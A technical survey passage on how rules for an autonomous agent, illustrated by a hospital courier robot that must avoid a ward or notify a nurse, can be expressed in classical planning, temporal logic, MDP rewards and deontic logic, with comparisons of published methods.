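The calculations with penalties and limits left out Rule 2 because a policy that depends only on the robot's location can't follow it. Suppose the robot has just arrived in R. It must notify the nurse if it came through the ward but not if it took the detour, and its location is the same either way. A policy that stops in R leaves visits to the ward unreported. A policy that notifies in R does so even after a detour, and it keeps notifying forever because the robot is still in R afterwards. A policy that notifies in W keeps the robot in the ward for the same reason, so the medicine never arrives.

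The designer can also let the policy depend on the fact *notified*. The robot then sends its notice from the ward and moves on once *notified* is true. This works only because the robot can send the notice from the ward. If it had to report in person at a desk in R, the policy would again have to depend on which way the robot had come.

### Temporal logic and automata

A more general solution is to state the rule in a temporal logic and let a program work out what the robot has to remember. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes sequences of states, and LTLf is its version for finite runs. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, define when a formula is true at position i of a run s0, s1, …, sn:

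```
p          p is true in state si
¬φ         φ is not true at i
φ ∧ ψ      φ and ψ are both true at i
X φ        i < n, and φ is true at i + 1             "next"
φ U ψ      ψ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and
           φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j       "until"
F φ        short for  true U φ                       "eventually"
G φ        short for  ¬F ¬φ                          "always"
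```

A run satisfies a formula that is true at position 0. The courier's rules become

```
Rule 1     G ¬at(W)
Rule 2     G ( at(W) → F notified )
```

These match the PDDL3 constraints *always* and *sometime-after*. Unlike PDDL3, LTLf allows nesting, so a designer can also require the robot to stay in the ward until it has notified the nurse:

```
G ( at(W) → ( at(W) U notified ) )
```

For infinite runs, LTL uses the same definitions without the last position n, which can change what a formula means. On an infinite run, G F at(P) requires the robot to be at the pharmacy infinitely often. On a finite run, it requires only that the run end there, because "eventually" in the last state can refer to no other state.

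A program can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a run step by step. For Rule 2, two states are enough:

| Automaton state | The robot enters W | The robot notifies | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* | *owed* | *clear* | *clear* |
| *owed* | *owed* | *clear* | *owed* |

The automaton starts in *clear*, and a run obeys the rule if it ends in *clear*. This version responds to the act of notifying, so it doesn't need the permanent fact *notified*, and a later visit to the ward requires a new notice.

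The planner then works on the *product* of the MDP and the automaton, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a location and an automaton state. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s', q') under action a is T(s, a, s') if the automaton goes from q to q' on that step, and 0 otherwise. With six locations there are 12 pairs. Only eight can occur, because the robot moves only toward R and so never carries an unsent notice to P, A, B or C. One policy on these pairs is:

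| Location | *clear* | *owed* |
|---|---|---|
| P | move to A | cannot occur |
| A | move to B | cannot occur |
| B | move to C | cannot occur |
| C | move to R | cannot occur |
| W | move to R | move to R |
| R | stop | notify |

This is the same device as the classical planner's monitor atom. The atom *hold* is true exactly when the automaton is in *clear*, and the compiled goal {at(R), hold} is the pair (R, *clear*). Both double the number of possible states and change the robot's actions so that they update the extra bit. Expressing a rule about the past therefore depends on whether the state contains the necessary memory, much more than on whether the designer uses a plan or a policy.

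*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the product for MDPs in general. Its automaton reads the state that the agent is leaving, so it runs one step behind, much as the LCC compiler does. The paper considers runs that never end, such as those of a courier on permanent duty, which have no last state to put a condition on. Its logic LTLf+ therefore applies an LTLf formula to the beginnings of a run. The designer can require the formula to hold for at least one of them, for all of them, for infinitely many, or for all but finitely many. Rule 1 has to hold for all beginnings. Rule 2 requires that infinitely many beginnings leave no notice owed, so the robot may be late with a notice but may not put one off forever. Combined with the ordinary logical connectives, these four forms can express everything that LTL can.

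### Responding to chance

In the uncertain version of the problem, a fixed sequence of actions cannot include the instruction "notify if you slip into the ward", whereas the policy in the table above handles the slip. One fixed sequence does deliver the medicine and obey Rule 2 whatever happens, because it avoids the only uncertain action. It goes through the ward on purpose and then notifies.

Planners for fully observable nondeterministic problems, known as FOND planners, give each action a set of possible outcomes without probabilities. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, and Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Planning*, distinguish several ways for a policy to solve such a problem:

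- A *weak* solution reaches the goal in at least one possible run.
- A *strong* solution reaches the goal in every possible run.
- A *strong cyclic* solution reaches the goal in every *fair* run. A run is fair if, whenever one outcome of an action in some state occurs infinitely often, the action's other outcomes in that state do too.

To find the states with a strong solution, a planner starts from the goal states and works backwards. In each round, it adds every state with an action whose outcomes all lie in the set built so far. For weak solutions, one such outcome is enough. For the courier, the rounds add the following states, leaving out those that cannot occur:

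| Round | Never enter W, weak | Never enter W, strong | Rule 2 only, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | R | (R, *clear*) |
| 1 | C | C | (C, *clear*), (W, *clear*), (R, *owed*) |
| 2 | B | B | (B, *clear*), (W, *owed*) |
| 3 | A | nothing new | (A, *clear*), (P, *clear*) |
| 4 | P | | |

Delivery without entering the ward has a weak solution from the pharmacy but no strong one, because the only action that leads on from A may end in W. Delivery under Rule 2 alone has a strong solution. But P joins the set in round 3 only because moving into the ward guarantees success within three actions, while the detour may take four. A planner that takes its policy from these rounds therefore always sends the robot through the ward, past the sleeping patients.

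The courier has no strong cyclic solution under Rule 1 either, since it cannot undo an entry. Suppose instead that a slip left the robot in A. "Try again until you reach B" would then be strong cyclic but not strong, because the model allows the robot to slip forever. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1, the probability of n failures in a row is 0.1^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the robot reaches B with probability 1. But if the floor is wet all night, every attempt may fail, and the fairness assumption is wrong.

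Bonet and colleagues treat fairness as one example of a trajectory constraint on the environment. The policy must reach the goal only in runs that satisfy the constraint. In another example, an agent can reduce a number by one but observe only whether it is positive or zero. In the abstract model, the number might stay positive forever, so the policy "reduce it while it is positive" isn't a solution. The policy becomes a solution when the designer adds the constraint that a number reduced infinitely often, and increased only finitely often, reaches zero.

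If there is no strong solution, the agent can still follow a *best-effort* policy. One policy strictly dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does and in at least one more. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it, and Aminof and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists. It can follow a strong solution wherever there is one, and a weak solution in the remaining states that have one. Where there is neither, it can do anything. For delivery under Rule 1, a best-effort policy sends the courier on the detour. After a slip, the courier can no longer reach its goal, so the policy may leave it standing in the ward with the medicine.

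De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu avoid this with a *multi-tier goal*, a list of objectives in which each is at least as demanding as the one before. Their *adaptive* strategies guarantee as many objectives as possible at every point and keep as many of the others as possible achievable. For the courier, the easier objective could be delivery under Rule 2, and the harder one delivery under both rules. Going through the ward and notifying would guarantee the easier objective but rule out the harder one. An adaptive courier therefore takes the detour and notifies the nurse if it slips, which is presumably what the hospital wanted. But the method would choose the detour even if the robot slipped 999 times in 1,000, because it counts an objective as achievable if there is any chance of success.

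### Limits on probability

The constraint "At most 5% of deliveries may enter W" limits the share of runs that enter the ward. A plan in a deterministic model has only one run, so that share is either 0 or 100%, and any limit below 100% becomes a ban. A FOND planner can't express the limit either, because its model lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities.

Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a *Markov chain*, which has transition probabilities but no choices left, so every requirement on runs has a definite probability. Without a policy, as Makarova and Abbas note, one can compute only the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could give. For the requirement that the robot stay out of the ward until it reaches R, these are 0.9 and 0.

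A single entry into the ward breaks Rule 1, but nobody can tell from one delivery whether the robot's policy breaks the 5% limit. Even twenty deliveries provide little evidence, because a robot that enters the ward on 10% of deliveries, twice the permitted rate, has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of completing twenty without entering it.

The nearest equivalent in classical planning is a limit on frequency. The planner could treat twenty deliveries as one long run, use a monitor to count entries into the ward, and allow at most one. The shortest plan would then include one deliberate trip through the ward, the maximum allowed.

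### Behaviour that no Markov reward can express

A *Markov reward* depends only on the agent's latest step, as R(s, a) does in the usual MDP. Much of reinforcement learning relies on the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that maximising the expected sum of such a signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this claim by describing a task as a *set of acceptable policies*. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. The paper proves that for some tasks no such Markov reward exists.

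For example, suppose a hospital courier makes one trip in the morning and one in the evening, each through either a left or a right corridor. The hospital wants it to use a different corridor each time, in either order, to share out the noise. In the morning, the reward is *a* for going left and *b* for going right. In the evening, it is *c* for going left and *d* for going right.

| Morning | Evening | Total reward | Acceptable |
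|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | a + d | yes |
| right | left | b + c | yes |
| left | left | a + c | no |
| right | right | b + d | no |

The acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the other two, whatever values a, b, c and d take. This rules out even a weaker version of the definition, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies c and d by the same factor.

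Abel and colleagues give another example, a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. Such tasks are not rare. For each setting they tested, they drew 200 random sets of policies in small random environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can find a matching reward or show that none exists, in polynomial time. However, the designer has to know the environment, and a task may have a matching reward in each of two buildings but no single reward that works in both.

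Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply that a goal should be a preference over what happens, meaning over probability distributions of histories, and not over policies. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Their discount factor may vary from step to step. Four of the axioms are the standard ones for expected utility:

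- *Completeness*: any two distributions are comparable, if only as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the new axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, putting the same step in front of two continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The earlier step can therefore weaken that preference but not reverse it.

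The corridor task violates this axiom, since going left in the evening is better after a morning on the right and worse after a morning on the left. Rule 2 also violates it, because notifying in R is better than stopping if the robot came through the ward, and a waste of an action if it didn't. Adding memory again solves the problem. If the designer splits "evening" into "evening after left" and "evening after right", a reward of 1 for changing corridors expresses the task. Bowling and colleagues are right that the example fails for lack of memory, but their remedy requires the designer to change the state as well as the reward, and to know already which part of the past matters.

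*Reward machines* combine this memory with the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markovian again. They are finite automata that output rewards, so they can't count without limit. If the courier may visit the ward any number of times and send the notices later, one per visit, no finite automaton can track how many are still due. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) replaces the automaton with a richer language that can count.

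Memory doesn't help with every violation of the axioms. Suppose the hospital wants the fewest moves, provided the probability of entering W is at most 0.2. For a single delivery, the detour is better than the ward, because going through the ward breaks the limit. But if this delivery comes up only one time in ten, and the robot otherwise works on another floor, going through the ward makes the overall probability of entry 0.1. Both routes are then within the limit, and the ward is better because it is shorter. This reversal of preference violates independence.

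An absolute ban that takes priority over speed violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Under a ban on entering the ward, a slow delivery that avoids the ward ranks below a fast one that avoids it but above a delivery through it. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. No such gamble exists, because any chance of entering the ward makes a gamble worse than the slow delivery. In a finite MDP, a large enough penalty for entering the ward still makes the right deterministic policy optimal, even though it ranks some gambles differently than the ban does.

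Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow, since hospitals do set limits of this kind. Such limits can even express the corridor task without extra memory. If the expected number of trips through each corridor is capped at one, a deterministic policy passes if it alternates corridors and fails if it repeats one. But a courier that tosses a coin before each trip also passes, even though it repeats a corridor half the time.

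Later work examines more of these limits. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. They argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

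They also prove that LTL and reward machines can each express tasks that the other can't. An LTL formula scores each run as 1 or 0, so it can't rank three guaranteed outcomes as good, better and best, which numerical rewards can do easily. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) measures something different when it calls reward machines less expressive than LTL because they cannot handle conditions on infinite runs.

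Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward function as syntax whose meaning is the ranking of policies it produces, so different reward functions can mean the same thing. They list constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. Of these, they mark only strict priorities as unsuited to dynamic programming, the step-by-step method based on the Bellman equation.

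### Agents that derive their goals from norms

All these encodings start from a goal or rule already written for the planner. In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Straßer (2024) instead let the agent derive its goals from norms as its situation changes. They write a norm as a pair (p, q), where q becomes a goal either when p is true (*factual detachment*) or when p is itself a goal (*deontic detachment*).

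In Pardo and Straßer's running example, the agent wants to meet a friend at a party, and guests at a party ought to bring snacks. With factual detachment, the agent's only goal at home is to meet the friend, so it may go straight to the party. There it acquires the goal of having snacks, which it can't achieve because the shops have closed by then. Pardo and Straßer's planners avoid this by simulating each plan before carrying it out. A plan is a solution when its final state s satisfies β(s), the set of goals that the agent would have in s. Buying snacks first is therefore a solution, whereas going straight to the party leaves the agent without the snacks that β(s) requires.

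An ordinary planner may be able to do everything such an agent does. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested a translation into a planning problem without norms. It adds a fact *needSnacks*, which is true whenever the agent is at the party, and makes *final* the only goal. Two closing actions can make *final* true. One can be used if the agent needs snacks and has them, the other if it doesn't need them. Pardo and Straßer extend this translation to any set of norms under factual detachment, with up to 2^n closing actions for n norms.

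They still argue that the most interesting versions of their system don't reduce to planning. Their translations reproduce only two of their six planners, and none of those that pursue goals one after another by extending or revising a plan. They also doubt that anyone could translate the more elaborate deontic logics, which resolve conflicts between norms. The closing actions have effects that depend on the state, and removing that dependence requires either an exponential number of actions or giving up some of the heuristics that make planners fast.

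These are good arguments about cost, but they don't show that norms change which plans are acceptable. Pardo and Straßer themselves prove that, under factual detachment, a final state passes their test exactly when ¬p ∨ q holds in it for every norm (p, q). PDDL accepts such formulas as goals, so the designer can write

```
meet ∧ ( ¬party ∨ snacks )
```

and needs no closing actions at all. For other logics, β(s) still depends only on the state. One could therefore compute it for every state in advance and give the planner a list of the states that satisfy their own goals.

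In a puzzle about military orders, a captain orders the heating on in winter, a major orders the window closed in winter, and a colonel orders the window open whenever the heating is on. The colonel outranks the major, who outranks the captain. One logic repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition is met, unless it conflicts with an order already chosen. While the heating is off, the resulting goal is "heating on, window closed". Once the heating is on, the colonel's order applies and the goal becomes "heating on, window open". Of the four possible states, only "heating on, window open" satisfies the goal it produces, so a classical planner with that fixed goal would end in the same state.

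With many facts, such a list could be far too long to compute or store, while the norms fit on a page. The reduction is therefore possible but often impractical. This is compatible with Pardo and Straßer's conclusion that there is no reduction "at least for any significant decrease in complexity".

Deriving goals from norms also doesn't remove the need for memory. If the designer writes Rule 2 as the norm (at(W), notified), a courier that went through the ward without reporting passes the test in R, because it is no longer in W. The designer has to write (entered, notified) instead, which uses the same permanent fact as Weld and Etzioni's restore condition.

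The table below compares how a designer can state each kind of requirement. "Yes" means the designer can state the requirement, even if no plan or policy satisfies it.

| Requirement | Classical plan | Strong policy | Policy maximising a Markov reward | Policy with limits on cost or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter W | Yes, for entries that the model predicts | Yes | Through a large enough penalty | Yes, with a limit of zero |
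| After entering W, notify | With a monitor atom | With an automaton state | With an automaton state | With an automaton state |
| Take the detour and notify only after a slip | No | With an automaton state | With an automaton state | With an automaton state |
| Reach R whatever the outcomes | The model has only one outcome | Yes | With probability 1 | With probability 1 |
| Enter W in at most 5% of runs | No | No | Only by tuning a penalty | Yes |
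| Trade time against entries at a fixed price | Through action costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use a different corridor on each trip | With a monitor atom | With an automaton state | With an automaton state | With two limits if the policy is deterministic, otherwise with an automaton state |

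## Norms that can be broken, and duties that follow a breach

When Rule 1 is a hard constraint, Rule 2 never applies. But the courier may slip, or building work may close the detour while a patient waits for medicine. The hospital would then rather have a robot that goes through the ward and tells the nurse than one with no plan. To allow this, the designer has to treat Rule 1 as a norm, which the agent can break.

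Norms can also conflict. Suppose a third rule requires urgent medicine to reach the room within three moves. The detour takes four, so the courier can't obey both this rule and Rule 1. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines a conflict as two obligations that cannot both be met. If both are hard constraints, no plan satisfies them. The result is worse in standard deontic logic, where the two obligations together imply an obligation to do the impossible. Anything follows from an impossibility, so everything becomes obligatory, which logicians call normative explosion. Kasenberg and Scheutz prevent this by ranking the norms, so that the agent may break the weaker one in a conflict.

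### Rule 2 in deontic logic

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause trouble in deontic logic even without a conflict. The standard example is Roderick Chisholm's, from 1963, about a man who ought to help his neighbours and to tell them that he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. The courier's rules have the same structure once the hospital adds that a robot which stayed out of the ward should not bother the nurse. With e for "the robot enters the ward" and n for "it notifies the nurse", the rules and the facts are:

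```
1.  O ¬e                  stay out of the ward
2.  O (¬e → ¬n)           if you stay out, send no notice
3.  e → O n               if you enter, send a notice
    or  O (e → n)
4.  e                     the robot has entered
```

In ordinary language the four statements are consistent and none of them follows from the others. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, explains why standard deontic logic can't preserve both properties. Lines 1 and 2 give O ¬n. If line 3 is e → O n, then lines 3 and 4 give O n, so the robot is obliged both to notify and not to notify. If line 3 is O (e → n), the contradiction disappears, but line 3 follows from line 1, because "if e then n" is true whenever e is false. O (e → ¬n) follows from line 1 in the same way, so this version of Rule 2 gives a robot in the ward no guidance.

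Planners can avoid the paradox by checking norms against the run a plan would produce. They then need a way to compare runs that break different norms.

### Charging for breaches in a classical plan

Krzisch and Meneguzzi write a conditional norm as a tuple ⟨μ, χ, ρ, C⟩, where μ is "obligation" or "prohibition", χ is the set of facts that make up the context, ρ is an action and C is the penalty for violating the norm. Their example is ⟨obligation, at(England), driveLeft(a, b), 20⟩. An agent violates a norm in a state where χ holds if it performs a prohibited ρ or fails to perform an obligatory one.

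Rule 1 fits this format as ⟨prohibition, at(P), move(P, W), C⟩, with a similar norm for any other way into the ward. Rule 2 fits less well. Under ⟨obligation, at(W), notify(W), C⟩, the norm still applies after the robot sends its notice, because the robot is still in the ward. When it then moves to R instead of notifying again, it violates the norm and incurs the penalty C. The designer can instead write Rule 2 as the PDDL3 trajectory constraint sometime-after at(W) notified, which is the second kind of norm that Krzisch and Meneguzzi offer.

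Krzisch and Meneguzzi's planner distinguishes two kinds of violation in an unfinished plan. An *absolute violation* cannot be repaired, as when the courier has entered the ward. A *current violation* can still be repaired, as when the courier has entered but could yet send a notice. The TCORE compiler relies on the same distinction when it blocks some actions and leaves other constraints to be checked at the goal. Krzisch and Meneguzzi's planner can do this too, but it can also search for the plan with the lowest total of action costs and penalties. Another setting searches only for plans that violate a norm, which an agent new to a system might use to find out what the sanctions are.

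The minimum-cost search always extends the unfinished plan with the lowest cost. It adds the penalty for an absolute violation immediately, but leaves out the penalty for a current violation until the plan reaches the goal, since a later action might still repair the breach. If a plan reaches the goal with a duty still unfulfilled, the planner adds the penalty and puts the plan back in the queue. It returns that plan only if it doesn't find a lower-cost one first.

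Suppose each of the courier's actions costs 1, entering the ward costs a further 0.5, and never reporting the entry costs 2. In the certain version of the problem, the main steps are:

```
cost   plan so far              what the planner does
1.5    enter W                  has added 0.5 for breaking Rule 1
2.5    enter W, go to R         finds a notice owed, requeues at 4.5
3.5    enter W, notify, go to R finds nothing owed, returns this plan
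4.0    detour                   never takes it from the queue
4.5    enter W, go to R         never takes it from the queue again
```

Sending the notice from R instead of W also costs 3.5. If the hospital raises the cost of entry to 2, the detour wins:

| Plan | Actions | Total, entry costs 0.5 | Total, entry costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ward with a notice | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
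| Ward in silence | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |

The two penalties affect different decisions. A robot in the ward reports its entry if the penalty for silence is more than 1, the amount that the extra action adds to the plan's total. Above that threshold, the robot stays out only if the penalty for entry is also more than 1. If a hospital raises the penalty for silence to 1,000 to stop unreported visits, the robot will therefore report every visit but make just as many.

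Krzisch and Meneguzzi tested how fast such planners run, not how sensible their plans are. They used blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks, and a small domain in which agents visit bars, get drunk and must not drive until they have slept. They compared forward search with Graphplan, an older algorithm that builds a layered graph of facts and actions and searches it backwards from the goal. When the planners had to find compliant plans in blocksworld, only a version of Graphplan that abandoned a partial plan at its first violation still returned solutions after about the fiftieth problem. In the drink-driving domain, forward search was faster.

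That version of Graphplan handles only conditional norms, because tracking trajectory constraints backwards is complicated. Krzisch and Meneguzzi compared two forward planners that find minimum-cost plans with trajectory constraints. One rebuilds the whole partial plan each time it checks the norms, while the other stores the norms' status and was faster on large problems. Neither uses a heuristic, because usefully estimating the remaining cost would require predicting future penalties as well as future actions.

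### Emergencies and exceptions

Combining moves and breaches in a single total requires the designer to decide how many moves a breach is worth. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, avoid this by letting the agent's controller choose whether time or compliance comes first. They use "policy" to mean a rule book. Their planner is written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy every rule of a program.

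The rule book permits, forbids or requires actions under stated conditions. Some rules are strict, meaning that they have no exceptions, though agents can still violate them. Others contain the word "normally" and allow exceptions. In one test domain, an agent should normally not enter a room that is on fire, but it may do so with protective equipment. Entering with the equipment is therefore an exception, while entering without it is a breach. If the hospital makes an exception to Rule 1 for cardiac arrests, a courier that crosses the ward in such a case has committed no breach to report under Rule 2. If the hospital still wants a notice, it has to attach Rule 2 to the entry itself rather than to the breach.

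Tummala and Inclezan add penalties to an existing rule language. At each step, the agent incurs a penalty for every applicable rule it breaks, whether by doing something forbidden or by not doing something required. An earlier version of the system had a "risky" mode that ignored the rules and looked for the shortest plan, so it treated driving at pedestrians on a crossing as no worse than entering a closed street.

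The new modes differ in what the agent minimises first. With the courier's original penalties, and Rule 2 as a duty to notify as the next action after entering, they give these plans:

| Mode | What the agent minimises | Courier's plan | Actions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Time, then penalties | Ward in silence | 2 | 2.5 |
| Non-emergency | Penalties, then time | Detour | 4 | 0 |
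| Time limit of 3 | Penalties, within the limit | Ward with a notice | 3 | 0.5 |

The first two rows are the same for any penalties above zero. The emergency courier doesn't report its entry because the notice takes time, although an emergency is when the hospital would most expect a breach and want to hear about it.

Tummala and Inclezan's framework offers a remedy because it doesn't rely on penalties alone. In their traffic domain, ordinary offences carry a penalty of 1 to 3 points, but ignoring pedestrians or a stopped school bus carries 50, and a hard constraint rejects any plan with a penalty that high. For dilemmas in which every plan harms someone, the controllers can replace this constraint with an instruction to minimise such harm before anything else. If the hospital gives silence the same status, Rule 2 becomes a hard constraint but Rule 1 doesn't, so the emergency courier goes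 through the ward and notifies.

The traffic domain has fourteen locations and a choice of speeds. For one journey, the non-emergency agent takes a legal route that lasts 67 time units and includes a stop for the school bus. The emergency agent goes the wrong way into a "Do not enter" street and speeds on all four stretches of road, which takes 30 time units and incurs 15 penalty points. It drives two of the stretches at 45 miles per hour, but by the stated timings and penalties, driving them at 85 would save 10 time units at no extra penalty. The printed plan is therefore not optimal unless the model limits the speeds on those roads for some unstated reason.

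Choosing speeds makes planning slower. The solver took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds in the first ten traffic scenarios, which had six speeds, and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds in three more with eleven speeds. The earlier system took less than 2 seconds in every scenario, but it didn't optimise driving time. Tummala and Inclezan then had the solver skip rules about actions the agent could not physically perform at that moment, which reduced the times to about 3 and 5 seconds respectively.

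### Ranking futures without prices

Someone still has to set the penalties. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande instead derive an order of badness from the rules themselves. They work with GOLOG, an agent programming language built on the situation calculus, a logic in which each situation is a history of actions. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ.

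The ranking starts with all the rules. A rule is *exceptional* if an agent that meets its condition can't obey every rule in the set. The next set contains only the exceptional rules, and the procedure repeats until the set stops shrinking. A course of action has rank 0 if it complies with the first set, rank 1 if it complies only from the second set onwards, and so on.

The courier's first set contains both rules. Rule 2 applies only to robots that have broken Rule 1 by entering the ward. This makes Rule 2 exceptional, so the second set contains only Rule 2. When Rule 2 is the only rule, a robot that enters can obey it, so the third set is empty.

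| What the courier does | First set it complies with | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of W | Rules 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Enters W and notifies next | Rule 2 | 1 |
| Enters W and does something else next | The empty set | 2 |

In Chisholm's example, telling the neighbours and then helping has rank 0, and telling them without helping has rank 2. Not telling them has rank 1, whether or not the man goes on to help. Claßen and Delgrande get the same three ranks for the "gentle murder", a well-known puzzle in which Smith should not murder Jones, but should do it gently if he does. In a milder version, a household robot ought not to touch an antique vase, but ought to be gentle if it has to move the vase.

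For a restricted class of rules, a compiler can turn the ranks into a number that starts at 0 and grows with each bad action, which an ordinary planner can then minimise. The compiler also adds facts that record what the agent has just done, which work like monitor atoms. Rules about sequences cover only two consecutive actions, so a courier that carries on to R and notifies from there is one action too late and has the same rank as a courier that stays silent.

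The ranks express only an order, but the compiled number is a sum, and adding ranks treats them as amounts. Two gentle murders then count as exactly as bad as one brutal murder. The amounts are also arbitrary when combined with another measure. If the designer adds the courier's rank to its number of actions, the detour scores 4 + 0, going through the ward with a notice scores 3 + 1, and going through in silence scores 2 + 2, so all three plans tie.

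The ranking also fails to distinguish exceptions from breaches. Suppose that one ought not to eat with one's hands, except when eating pizza. Eating pizza by hand should be faultless, but the procedure gives it rank 1, because the pizza rule is exceptional in the same way as Rule 2. It follows that one ought not to eat pizza at all. Claßen and Delgrande borrowed the procedure from reasoning about what is normal, where ranking an unusual case lower makes sense. They point out this problem and suggest trying other systems of conditional rules.

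### Suspending norms in an MDP

An agent in an uncertain world may have no chance of obeying all its norms. A planner that maximises the probability of complete obedience then can't choose between policies, because that probability is zero for all of them. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the agent suspend a norm temporarily in exchange for a penalty.

Each norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where w is a positive weight and φ is an LTL formula. The planner combines the MDP with one automaton per norm, as in the product for Rule 2 earlier. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to *keep* or *suspend* each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the new state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had not happened, and the agent incurs a penalty of w. The planner minimises the expected discounted total of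 these penalties, which takes priority over any ordinary task reward. During the run, the agent also reconsiders which norms it should count as having suspended earlier, given what has happened since.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), don't get damaged (200), don't let humans get injured (40,000), and don't talk to people while they are speaking (5). The discount factor was 0.99.

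In one scenario, a puddle that could damage the robot will evaporate in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while vacuuming up the puddle costs 200, so the robot waits and cleans elsewhere if necessary. In another, broken glass is on the floor, and a human in the next room comes in with probability 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step costs at least 1 + 0.125 · 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

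In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who is probably on the phone. It interrupts the call and then leaves the glass where it is for good:

```
interrupt the call       5 · 0.99 · 0.8    =    3.96
leave the glass forever  1 / (1 − 0.99)    =  100
total                                      =  103.96   (vacuuming: 200)
```

This last result depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. At 0.999, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to keep the floor clean. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable, and they do it mainly to keep the totals finite. The time and memory the method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms.

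The courier's designer has to add delivery as a norm alongside the two rules, for example "the medicine is always in R" with weight 1. If delivery were only a task, the norms would take priority over it, and the robot would stay in the pharmacy, where it can't slip. With the added norm, each step until the robot arrives adds 1 to the total weight of its violations, as dirty rooms do for the vacuum cleaner. If we ignore discounting, the robot takes the detour when the weight of Rule 1 is above about 2.11, the same threshold as for an ordinary penalty.

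The automata add the memory needed to apply Rule 2. The courier sends its notice from R because stopping in the ward to send it would mean suspending Rule 1 for another step and delaying the delivery. It could avoid the duty by suspending Rule 2 while it passes through W, since the automaton would then never register the entry. That would incur a single penalty, whereas sending the notice incurs none once the medicine has arrived, so the courier has no reason to do it.

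### Charging for silence or paying for a notice

A reinforcement learner has no model from which to compute such costs, so the designer has to build the norms into its rewards. One way is to add a *restraining bolt*, named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*. This separate component monitors the run and gives the learner extra reward when the run satisfies a temporal formula. As with a reward machine, the learner also needs the state of the formula's automaton as an input.

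With rewards, it is tempting to encode Rule 2 by paying the robot for notifying the nurse after an entry. Take the courier with an entry cost of 2, which chose the detour when silence also cost 2. The table shows what happens to its total costs if the designer drops the charge for silence and pays out 2 instead, either for a notice that follows an entry or for any run that satisfies Rule 2:

| Plan | Charge 2 for silence | Pay 2 for a notice after entry | Pay 2 for satisfying Rule 2 |
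|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ward with a notice | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ward in silence | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Once the robot is in the ward, all three schemes give it the same incentive to report, because a notice always improves its total by 1. But if a scheme rewards the notice, the route through the ward has the best total, so the robot disturbs the patients to earn the reward.

In the last column, the bolt rewards runs that satisfy the formula G (at(W) → F notified), and the detour satisfies it too. Every compliant run receives the reward, so the plans rank in the same order as when the robot is penalised for failing to notify. The bolt must give the reward only once, at the end of the delivery. The formula is already satisfied while the robot stands in the pharmacy, so a reward of 2 at every such step would teach the robot to stay there.

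### Planning models and shaped rewards compared

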